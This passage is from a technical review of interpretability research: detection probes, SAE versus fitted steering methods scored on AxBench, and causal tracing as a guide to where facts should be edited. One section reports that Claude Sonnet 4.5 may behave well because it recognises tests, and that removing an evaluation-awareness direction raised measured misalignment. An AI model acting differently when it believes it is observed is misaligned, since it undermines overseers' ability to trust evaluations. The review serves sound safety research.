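| AlphaEvolve, final | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention, with long training texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The early AlphaEvolve design was MultiMax with a learned weighting of the heads instead of a plain sum. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value across the text, and adds gates and extra penalties during training. AlphaEvolve therefore arrived at the same central idea as the researchers, which supports their diagnosis.

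The support is limited because the search wasn't free of human theory. The researchers point out that text classifiers have long used maxima over local windows, with precedents from 2011 and 2014. The language model that proposed changes to the programs was very likely trained on text about this technique. AlphaEvolve also produces no reliable explanation of why its designs work. Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts included a request for crazy ideas.

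### How much the tie is worth

The selected rolling probe has a recovered share of 0.89 and MultiMax has one of −1.82, with the attention probe as the baseline and AlphaEvolve's final design as the best option. The gap between the rolling probe and AlphaEvolve's design is well within the noise. The team trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the best validation score, then resampled those runs to see how often one design would beat another. The rolling probe beat AlphaEvolve's design in 51% of the resamples, and both beat the plain attention probe in more than 95%.

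The two approaches therefore tied, though not necessarily at the best possible result. For the four leading designs, the luckiest of the 100 runs had test errors between 1.7% and 2.2%, but the validation data weren't good enough to identify those runs in advance.

The two sides also had different information. The main text describes the search as scored on validation data, excluding false alarms on long prompts, but according to the appendix, the score included some long texts and counted both missed attacks and false alarms on them. AlphaEvolve never trained a probe on long texts, but it received feedback on how well each design handled them, which is the ability that the final test measures.

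The researchers doubt that this contaminated their results much, because AlphaEvolve's design also did well with another model and other data. That check is inconclusive, since the other data involved no jump in length. On that data, the median AUC was 0.983 for both AlphaEvolve's final design and the plain attention probe, and 0.979 for the hand-made rolling probe. These figures do support the diagnosis of dilution. A design that fixes dilution should not help where dilution isn't a problem, and neither the rolling probe nor AlphaEvolve's design beat the plain attention probe there.

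The human designers also had results to work from. They built the rolling probe after learning how MultiMax behaved, and they selected it after seeing the test results, over a variant with a slightly lower error but much wider error bars. AlphaEvolve was at a disadvantage because it had optimised an early version of the error measure with different weights. It's hard to say which side benefited more overall, but the comparison wasn't a clean test of either.

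The ranking also depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an earlier version of the analysis, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. The team changed this because the resulting probes missed too many attacks. Under the old weights, the rolling probe scored 0.88%, the plain attention probe 0.94% and AlphaEvolve's final design 0.96%. The attention probe beat AlphaEvolve's design despite missing 92% of long attacks.

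Training the attention probe on long texts gave the lowest error, 2.38%, without changing the probe's design. The probe can evidently learn to pick out a few tokens among a million if its training requires it. But training became 22 times as expensive, and the team had to build a special system to move data in and out of memory. Theory helped mainly by avoiding this expense, since the rolling probe came within 0.26 points of the attention probe's error after training only on short texts.

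If an average candidate in the search took as much computing to train as an ordinary short-text probe, the 2,500 candidates together took more than 100 times as much as one attention probe trained on long texts. The search is worth that much computing only if people reuse the design many times, for example for other kinds of misuse. It also needed a good deal of human work. The researchers describe running small searches, finding out why the gains didn't carry over to held-out data, and fixing the setup before starting a larger run. They believe that part of the early improvement came from lucky training runs, because the gains on the final test were smaller than those measured during the search.

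### Maxima in other detectors

Other teams have since used maxima for different tasks, with mixed results. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, hid personal data in 2,048-token documents. MultiMax detected it with 100% accuracy, while a small neural network that read the average activation across all tokens reached 72%. The two probes read different layers, so the difference in how they combine tokens may not explain the whole gap. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that a plain maximum had the highest average AUC in all six conditions for spotting made-up facts in long answers. For one model, the maximum's lead over averaging grew from 8.1 points to 12.1 when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, although the prompts and the mix of labels also changed.

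In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum score across tokens did worse than using the last token's score in all six cases, which covered truthfulness and sentiment. The researchers had fitted the probe's direction only at the last token, then used it to score every token. Kramár and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a probe with softmax weights and switched to a maximum for testing. Its error was 21.93%, against 5.35% for a probe that used the maximum in both training and testing. So replacing an average with a maximum is unsafe as a general rule, even where dilution is a problem.

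A later hand-made design extends the rolling-window idea. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that with softmax weights or hard maxima, a few technical words can trigger an alarm in an innocent conversation between experts. The paper's probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so a single suspicious passage counts for less. On requests about chemical weapons, it scored 81.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 70.1% for Kramár and colleagues' rolling probe, using a version of AUC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. It also led on the two other models. He, Sel and colleagues didn't include AlphaEvolve's design or run a search of their own, so the comparison doesn't show whether automated search would have found the same improvement.

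## Sparse autoencoder features against simple directions in steering

Steering is a harder test of a hypothesis about representations than probing, because the researcher changes an activation and the model's answer has to change in the predicted way. If an SAE has found the model's direction for China, pushing activations along it should make the model talk about China. A difference-in-means vector should do the same with far less compute. The alternatives to both are methods that optimize the steering on examples, and prompting the model to mention China.

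### From clamped latents to prompts

One way to steer with an SAE is to clamp a latent, which means holding it at a fixed value while the model writes. *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) sets out the steps. The SAE converts an activation $x$ into a list of latent values $z(x)$. The researcher replaces the value of one latent $f$ with a number $\alpha$ and converts the list back into an activation. She also adds back whatever the SAE's reconstruction lost. The conversion back is linear, so the other latents cancel out and the result is

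$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (\alpha - z_f(x))\, d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength that varies by token. A token on which the latent is inactive gets the full push, and one on which it already equals $\alpha$ gets none. A simpler version adds $\alpha d_f$ to every token.

A difference-in-means vector needs only two averages and a strength. ReFT-r1 (rank-one representation finetuning) keeps the assumption that a single direction $w$ is enough but finds it by gradient descent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AxBench*, the benchmark that set off most of this debate. During training, each token $i$ gets a detection value $a_i = \max(0, h_i \cdot w)$, and the method adds $w$ to every activation with a strength equal to the average of the $k$ largest detection values in the text. Gradient descent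 then adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} |a_i|.$$

The first term rewards a $w$ that makes the model likely to write the tokens $y_t$ of example answers containing the concept. The second keeps $w$ from responding to every token. After training, the researcher adds $w$ at a chosen strength like any other steering vector.

Among the finetuning methods, which don't use a single direction, full finetuning adjusts all the model's weights, LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a somewhat richer edit to the activations. For prompting, a second language model writes an instruction, such as to mention baseball in every answer, and the researcher places it before the user's request.

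| Method | Supplied by theory | Supplied by fitting or trial |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | The premise that a sparse dictionary will contain the concept | The dictionary, from unlabelled text; the strength |
| Difference-in-means | The rule for computing the direction | The strength |
| ReFT-r1 | The premise that one direction is enough | The direction and the strength |
| Finetuning | Almost nothing | The new weights or edits |
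| Prompting | Nothing about the model's internals | The wording |

### How AxBench scores an answer

Wu and colleagues compared these methods at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents, so every concept came with a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods could use up to 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

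For each concept, the team took ten everyday instructions and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength and the other five to score it. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept ($c$), whether it addressed the instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

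or 0 if any rating is 0.

Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show how harsh the harmonic mean is. With an "alcohol" latent clamped, Gemma-2-9B gave the correct French for "good evening" and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer was rated 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" latent clamped, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The ratings were 2, 0 and 1, which have an ordinary average of 1 but a harmonic mean of 0. This makes sense for a test of control, because it is easy to force a concept into a text if the rest of the text can be ruined.

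The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three of its ratings are 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the answers scored zero.

### Fitted methods win by a wide margin

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
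| Full finetuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE latent, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Linear probe's weights | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

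SAE latents did worse than difference-in-means at all four sites. Difference-in-means won on 52% to 64% of concepts, depending on the site, with ties counted as half a win. Both methods did far worse than ReFT-r1, which also steers with a single direction, and worse still than prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) closely reproduced the prompting score at one site, reporting 1.079 where Wu and colleagues got 1.075.

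The lower rows show that a method can detect a concept well and still be poor at producing it. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised its AUC for detecting the concept from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe had a detection AUC of 0.940 but was nearly useless for steering. A probe's weights only have to separate two sets of activations, and they can do so partly by cancelling out noise. Adding those weights to an activation needn't produce anything that later layers process as the concept.

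Wu and colleagues accept that the poor SAE result is partly due to the labels. An automatic pipeline wrote them, and it tends to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. A latent that steers well could still score 0 because its label was wrong.

### Choosing latents by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that people had been choosing the wrong latents. It distinguishes latents that mainly respond to patterns in the input from those that mainly change what the model writes, and reports that few do both and that the second kind is concentrated in later layers. Steering Gemma-2-2B with a layer 8 latent that responds to the word "primary" had no visible effect at low strength, and at high strength made the model repeat "school" over and over. Steering with a layer 22 latent for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose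 hair was a mess.

Their output score measures the second property without any labelled data. They multiply the latent's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn activations into words, which gives the 20 tokens the latent should promote most. Then they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the latent strongly amplified. If $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they compute

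$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p,$$

and the output score is the rise in $P$ caused by the amplification. This takes about six seconds per latent.

On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, Arad and colleagues discarded SAE latents with an output score below 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. ReFT-r1, a supervised method, had scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the same layers, so they describe SAEs as now competitive with supervised methods.

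The comparison favors the SAEs, partly because the filter drops difficult concepts instead of finding better latents for them. The SAEs' 0.546 is an average over the remaining concepts, while ReFT-r1's 0.630 covers all 500, including those for which the SAEs had no useful latent. A fair test would score ReFT-r1 on the same filtered set.

Second, even the unfiltered latents scored well above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused this, but their arithmetic probably contributed. They averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings. Suppose one answer gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both answers a score of 0. Averaging the ratings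 first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. The improvement over their own unfiltered figures, by factors of 1.9 and 1.2, is therefore a better measure of the filter's effect than the near-threefold gain over AxBench's figure.

In a later replication, *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the filter to Gemma-2-2B under AxBench's own protocol and found no gain. They caution that this doesn't refute the 9B result, because the model, the judge and the rule for choosing steering strengths all differed. In their own filter, an AI agent studies what activates a latent and what the latent promotes, and a language model then judges whether the latent is likely to steer well. Averaged over different numbers of retained concepts, this filter improved on the unfiltered scores by 23%. But the unfiltered average was only 0.140, so the gain brings SAEs roughly level with AxBench's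 figure for difference-in-means at that site.

Liu and colleagues do support the premise behind the output score. The agent had good descriptions of both the inputs and the outputs of 215 latents, and 71% of these promoted something different from what activated them. One latent responds to tourism and promotes names such as Malibu and Kauai. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

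### Labels from people instead of a pipeline

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human-written ones. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and found the tag this share predicted best. They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They then clamped each latent at 20 strengths, generated 20 answers at each, and used cross-validation to choose a strength for each pair.

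On several forums the latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, though worse than prompting. Tuning the strength for each latent probably doesn't explain the improvement over AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents, but *AxBench* describes choosing a strength for each concept. In Jørgensen and Hansen's control, a random sample of latents with their automatic labels did about as badly as in AxBench.

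The choice of latents and labels must therefore account for most of the improvement. But choosing latents with labelled examples didn't help in AxBench, which fixed the concept and then looked for the best latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead searched all combinations of latent and tag and kept the 50 that matched best, so they chose the concepts too. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept can't do that.

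The Stack Exchange tags also seem to be easier concepts than AxBench's labels. Prompting scored higher on them, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is simpler to understand. The LoRA reference comes from AxBench's harder list. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

Some of the zeros may be judging errors, which could lower any method's scores. Steering with an ornithology latent led the model to describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up alongside finches and sparrows, but the judge scored the output 0 for concept.

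### Theory or search?

One of Jørgensen and Hansen's results does favour the theory. When they removed the output score, the only part of their selection that measures a causal effect, the steering scores fell only modestly. Latents chosen purely by which posts activated them still pushed the model towards the matching topics. The linear representation hypothesis predicts this, and a correlation between latents and topics would not guarantee it.

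The rest of the evidence suggests that a latent's label is a poor guide and that the gains come from searching the dictionary. The improved SAE methods are therefore hybrids in which theory supplies a list of candidate directions and data or causal tests select among them. Whether the theory contributes to the gains depends on how well the same search would do on a list built without it. Neither reply includes that control, which could be a search over a dictionary of partly random directions. The omission matters because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had done almost as well as trained ones in probing.

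*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) comes closer to the right comparison. It steers text towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning tasks that runs from remembering to creating, and uses AxBench's scoring. Gradient search over sparse latents scored highest on five of the six levels. For "understand" it scored 0.950, against 0.907 for optimisation without the sparse latents and 0.752 for a contrastive steering vector. For "evaluate", optimisation scored 1.399 with the sparse latents and 1.389 without them. On this small set of tasks, search worked slightly better with the sparse representation than without it.

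*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) more cleanly separates the premise that one direction is enough from the rules for finding it. They trained a constant vector, added at a single layer like difference-in-means, to reproduce the changes in activations that a successful prompt causes. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, this vector scored 0.903, compared with 0.322 for difference-in-means and 0.191 for the SAE. Unsteered answers seldom contain the concept, so the baseline is close to zero, and the recovered shares relative to the fitted vector are about 0.36 for difference-in-means and 0.21 for the SAE. On the 2B model, the same training reached only 0.311, but training the vector to make the example answers more likely gave 0.504.

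Single directions that steer fairly well therefore exist, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Neither subtracting average activations nor choosing SAE features by their labels finds them reliably. Gradient descent does much better because it uses feedback on how the direction affects the model.

Heyman and Vandeputte's result also weakens Wu and colleagues' suggestion that ReFT-r1 might succeed mainly because it learns to detect and steer at the same time. A plain vector trained only on the example answers, without the detection step, scored 0.504 and 0.633 on the two models at layer 20, nearly the same as ReFT-r1's 0.509 and 0.630. Wu and colleagues had tried a similar vector and got scores near zero, probably because of details in the training.

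### Can steering beat a prompt?

Heyman and Vandeputte's best method combines fitting with an observation about mechanism. They compared activations with and without a steering prompt and saw that the prompt changes some tokens' activations strongly and barely touches others. Ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their method instead computes a strength for each token from its own activation,

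$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \max(0,\, h \cdot w + b)\, v,$$

and learns $w$, $b$ and the direction $v$ at every layer by imitating the prompt. It scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting.

In tests of simpler variants on the 9B model, fitting a constant vector to imitate prompts raised the score from 0.322 to 0.903. Doing this at every layer raised it to 1.053, and letting the strength vary by token added another 0.067. The insight about tokens was correct and useful, but most of the gain came from fitting. The method also needs a prompt that already works, because it learns from that prompt.

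Other fitted methods have reached similar scores. HyperSteer, a network trained to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, scored 1.091 on the 9B model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (November 2026) reported 0.867 for a small trained "shift adapter" on the 2B model and 0.914 for LoRA, but it used shorter answers and different instructions, so these scores can't be compared with the others. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered with 100 latents at once and beat a prompt in five of seven cases on its own task. However, it reports the best of 34 combinations of strength and budget for each case, which gives it an advantage over a fixed prompt.

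AxBench's score also doesn't measure damage outside the answer being rated. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 23 methods on 500 concepts and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Every activation-editing method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. On the 2B model, for a subset of 50 concepts, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 points and lowered the relevance of answers by 0.11, compared with 1.31 and 0.48 for Heyman and Vandeputte's method and 0.31 and 0.27 for difference-in-means. The table of these results omits methods whose overall score rose by less than 0.1, and neither SAE method appears in it.

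Yang and colleagues found that methods without optimisation generally had the worst balance of effect and damage. They suggest this is because a direction taken from averages or a dictionary gets no feedback about the behaviour it causes, which would also explain the scores above. Difference-in-means has a weak effect, but it keeps much of that effect with only a few examples, while ReFT-r1 and Heyman and Vandeputte's method need more data.

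Theory may also help predict which latents are worth trying. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the geometry of the dictionary to predict, before any steering, how strongly a latent must be steered. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of latents that did not respond sufficiently even at the highest strength tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 to 46% at layer 36. Screening out such latents would save a good deal of search, but it would not show whether the remaining latents steer better than directions that gradient descent finds without an SAE.

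### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting can be expected to work best for making a model mention a topic, because developers train models to follow instructions. It was poorly suited to Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which needed to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason, so good results may not carry over to ordinary use. Telling the model to forget about tests would only draw its attention to the possibility of one.

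The auditors instead subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations while it took the tests. Measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. Steering can disturb safety behaviour by itself, so a comparison with unrelated directions of the same strength is needed to tell how much of the rise comes from lost awareness.

This is a practical success for the linear representation hypothesis, which gave the auditors a reason to look for such a direction and a way to remove it. SAEs did not beat plain steering here either, so the result is not a success for them. The auditors also didn't need the precise control that AxBench scores, because a crude direction was enough to show that the original 0% could not be trusted.

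## Choosing the layer to edit or steer

A researcher who has found a good steering direction still has to choose the layer at which to add it. Editing a fact that a model has learned involves the same choice, because the edit changes the weights in only one or a few of dozens of layers. The intuitive approach is to find where the model represents the concept or fact and intervene there. The alternative is to try every layer and keep the one that works best. Researchers have been comparing the two approaches since 2023, first for editing facts and then for steering.

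### Causal tracing and ROME

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method for locating facts in a model together with a method for changing them. The locating method, causal tracing, is the form of activation patching in the Space Needle example, with random noise scrambling the subject. The tracing effect of an activation $v_{(t,\ell)}$, at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, is how much restoring it raises the probability of the right answer:

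$$\text{tracing effect} = p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r).$$

$s$ is the subject, $r$ the relation ("is in the city of") and $o$ the correct object. In the Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean sentence and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one place raises it to 0.5, that place has a tracing effect of 0.499. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. Averaged over many facts, the effects of MLP blocks were largest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

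The editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats a weight matrix $W$ in an MLP block as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that identifies the subject goes in as a key, and $Wk$ comes out as a value that carries facts about it. Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. ROME first finds a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Sweden", and then changes the matrix so that the university's key $k^*$ retrieves it:

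$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $W'k^* = v^*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary across ordinary text, and including its inverse keeps this product small for typical keys, so the edit leaves other facts mostly unchanged. The added term is a single column times a single row, so it has rank one.

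This algebra works at any layer, so the layer to edit must be chosen another way. Meng and colleagues used their averaged tracing results to choose layer 6 of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

### 652 facts in GPT-J

Many people took ROME's success as support for the tracing results behind it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact predicts where to edit it. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J knew, drawn from CounterFact, a dataset that supplies a false alternative for each true fact. Causal tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where existing methods made their edits; some seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts that the model stores near layer 6.

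The team edited the facts at nine different layers and measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In regressions predicting rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.947$), the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

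The ROME result by itself is weaker than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there were hardly any failures for tracing to predict. The last layer probably accounts for most of the variance that the choice of layer explains.

Other experiments in the same paper address this objection. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that spreads its edit over several layers, and with ordinary finetuning restricted to one layer or five. They also varied the goal of the edit. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much of the variance for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Checks with a second dataset, a second model, another localization method and other measures of success gave similar results.

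One of the new goals was to erase a fact, and another was to strengthen it. Knowing where a fact is stored didn't help with either, though it should have. The most revealing variant is Fact Forcing, which was designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. The editor adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and then changes the weights so that the model gives the correct answer despite the noise. This edit isn't needed in practice, but if tracing can predict the success of any edit, it should predict this one. With finetuning, the tracing effect explained an additional 3% of the variance, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. The relationship was statistically clear but didn't help in choosing a layer, since always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one.

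Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is odd, because swapping a transformer's layers usually wrecks the model, which suggests that it should matter where information enters the stream. They conclude more firmly that causal tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing measures where information about a fact travels during a run, while editing requires knowing which change to the weights will alter the answer most effectively.

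Some coarser findings from tracing did match the editing results. ROME works better on average when it edits at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found large effects. But tracing had also found large effects in attention layers, and researchers needed editing experiments to learn that MLP weights were the better target.

### Wrong place or wrong question

The 2023 result could mean that causal tracing fails to find where a fact is stored, or that it finds the right place but that place isn't the best one to edit. Later work has produced evidence for both explanations.

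*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts, gives a few examples of the first problem. Causal tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 when the prompt said that the Eiffel Tower is in the middle of the city, at layer 12 when the prompt was "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with a third wording. Because the layer changed with the wording, causal tracing couldn't identify a single layer to edit for this fact, although a few examples don't show how common the problem is.

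The clearest evidence for the second reading comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied two models that fill in hidden words in a text instead of writing from left to right. In both, causal tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLP blocks, so the location seems fairly secure. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. That is roughly what the override explanation predicts. The team chose its editing layers by a sweep.

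LLaDA's 0.98 is consistent with the findings of Hase and colleagues because it compares average profiles across layers, whereas they mainly tested whether differences between individual facts matter. A trace averaged over many facts may therefore still give a reasonable default layer, and some people still use it that way. The editing method *Moir* (2026), for example, traces 100 prompts in each of six models and edits the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reviews follow-up studies that found the same weak link between tracing and editing in more models and settings. It proposes instead choosing the layer using gradients for the old and new facts, which at least measure how sensitive the answer is to a change in the weights.

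Averaged causal tracing can also beat a weak default, such as always editing the last three layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three rules for choosing layers in Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, and none was best on every test. On a fine-grained test of whether edits generalise, layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0, against 70.9 for the last three layers. Tracing did worse on the matching test of whether unrelated knowledge stays intact, 17.4 against 19.8. A third rule, which chooses layers separately for each input, scored 76.3 and 19.7 on the two tests but did slightly worse than tracing on the coarser versions of both.

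The same question arises in research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that success at unlearning and editing does not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localization methods select. It adds that researchers have had no independent way to check these methods, since testing one against the parameters another identifies shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*'s test bed, experimenters choose which weights will store the knowledge before the model is trained on it. Because they know the true location, they can tell whether a method failed to find the knowledge or whether targeting the right location makes no difference.

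Where an edit is made may also matter less than how much the model's representations overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and changed only the model. With all three algorithms, models with less entangled representations lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. This gives a developer a reason to prefer some models over others, but it doesn't show which layer to edit.

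Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, give another reason why tracing might mislead an editor. An activation can be important because it gathers signals from earlier layers, even if the weights at that point store nothing relevant. To look for the relevant weights directly, they replaced the weights of one component at a time in a base model with those from a copy finetuned to follow instructions, and measured how far the base model's activations moved towards a direction for instruction following. The components that moved them furthest were in shallow layers, while the heads that gathered and passed on the signal were in middle layers.

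The team then used these scores to merge specialised models, giving more influence to the components that seemed to matter. This method had the best overall average among the merging methods they compared, so locating a capability in the weights can be useful. They still used search to choose the layer for their reference direction, steering at each candidate layer and keeping the one that best recovered the behaviour.

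### Ranking layers by separability

The theory does better in a second test, choosing layers for steering. The hypothesis is that a model represents a behaviour most cleanly at layers where examples with and without the behaviour lie far apart, and that adding a vector works best at those layers. Joschka Braun and colleagues introduced the discriminability index $d'$, which measures this separation, to predict which behaviours would respond to steering at all. Hundia and colleagues later used it to choose layers.

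The calculation starts from a difference-in-means vector $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$ at some layer. Let $\mu$ be the point halfway between the two averages. Any activation $a$ then has a position along the line through them,

$$\kappa_a = \frac{2\,(a - \mu)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}.$$

The positive average lies at $\mu + v/2$, so its position is $2(v/2)\cdot v/\|v\|^2 = 1$, and the negative average is at −1. The distance between the averages is therefore always 2, and $d'$ divides it by the typical spread of examples around their own average:

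$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{var}^+ + \mathrm{var}^-)}}.$$

Take two made-up layers with two numbers per activation and two pairs of examples.

| | Positive examples | Negative examples | Positions of positives | Positions of negatives | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (4, 1), (6, 3) | (2, 1), (0, 3) | 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −1.5 | 2/0.5 = 4 |
| Layer B | (2, 1), (8, 3) | (4, 1), (−2, 3) | −0.5, 2.5 | 0.5, −2.5 | 2/1.5 = 1.33 |

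Both layers have the same averages, (5, 2) and (1, 2), and hence the same steering vector, (4, 0). But at layer B the examples spread three times as widely along that vector, and one positive example lies on the negative side, so the rule is to steer at layer A. The researcher can apply this rule using only the activations already collected to compute the steering vector.

Hundia and colleagues tested the rule on five behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full sweep of 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs for each behaviour and model. On multiple-choice questions, using the layer with the highest $d'$ took 5 runs and gave a median recovered share of 83%. Choosing the best of the top three layers on validation data took 15 runs and raised the median to 97%.

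The rule sometimes did worse than the medians suggest, and it did worst on hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the best layer from the sweep raised the hallucination score from 0.36 to 0.80, while the top-ranked layer reached only 0.48 and the best of the top three 0.66. Across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the shortlist matched the sweep in seven and never beat it. But the median shortfall was only 0.02, or one question in 50, so this hybrid of rule and search works well for anyone with many behaviours to steer.

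The team also had the models write full answers, which another language model scored for the behaviour. In this test, the rule's success depended on which tokens supplied the activations for the steering vector.

| Activations used for the steering vector | Top layer, 5 runs | Best of top three, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Full answers: average over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
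| Full answers: last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Full answers: last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

With the last token of the response, steering itself was also less effective, and at the top-ranked layer it had no effect on hallucination in Gemma-2-9B. The rule worked best with averaging over the response, which is the more common practice.

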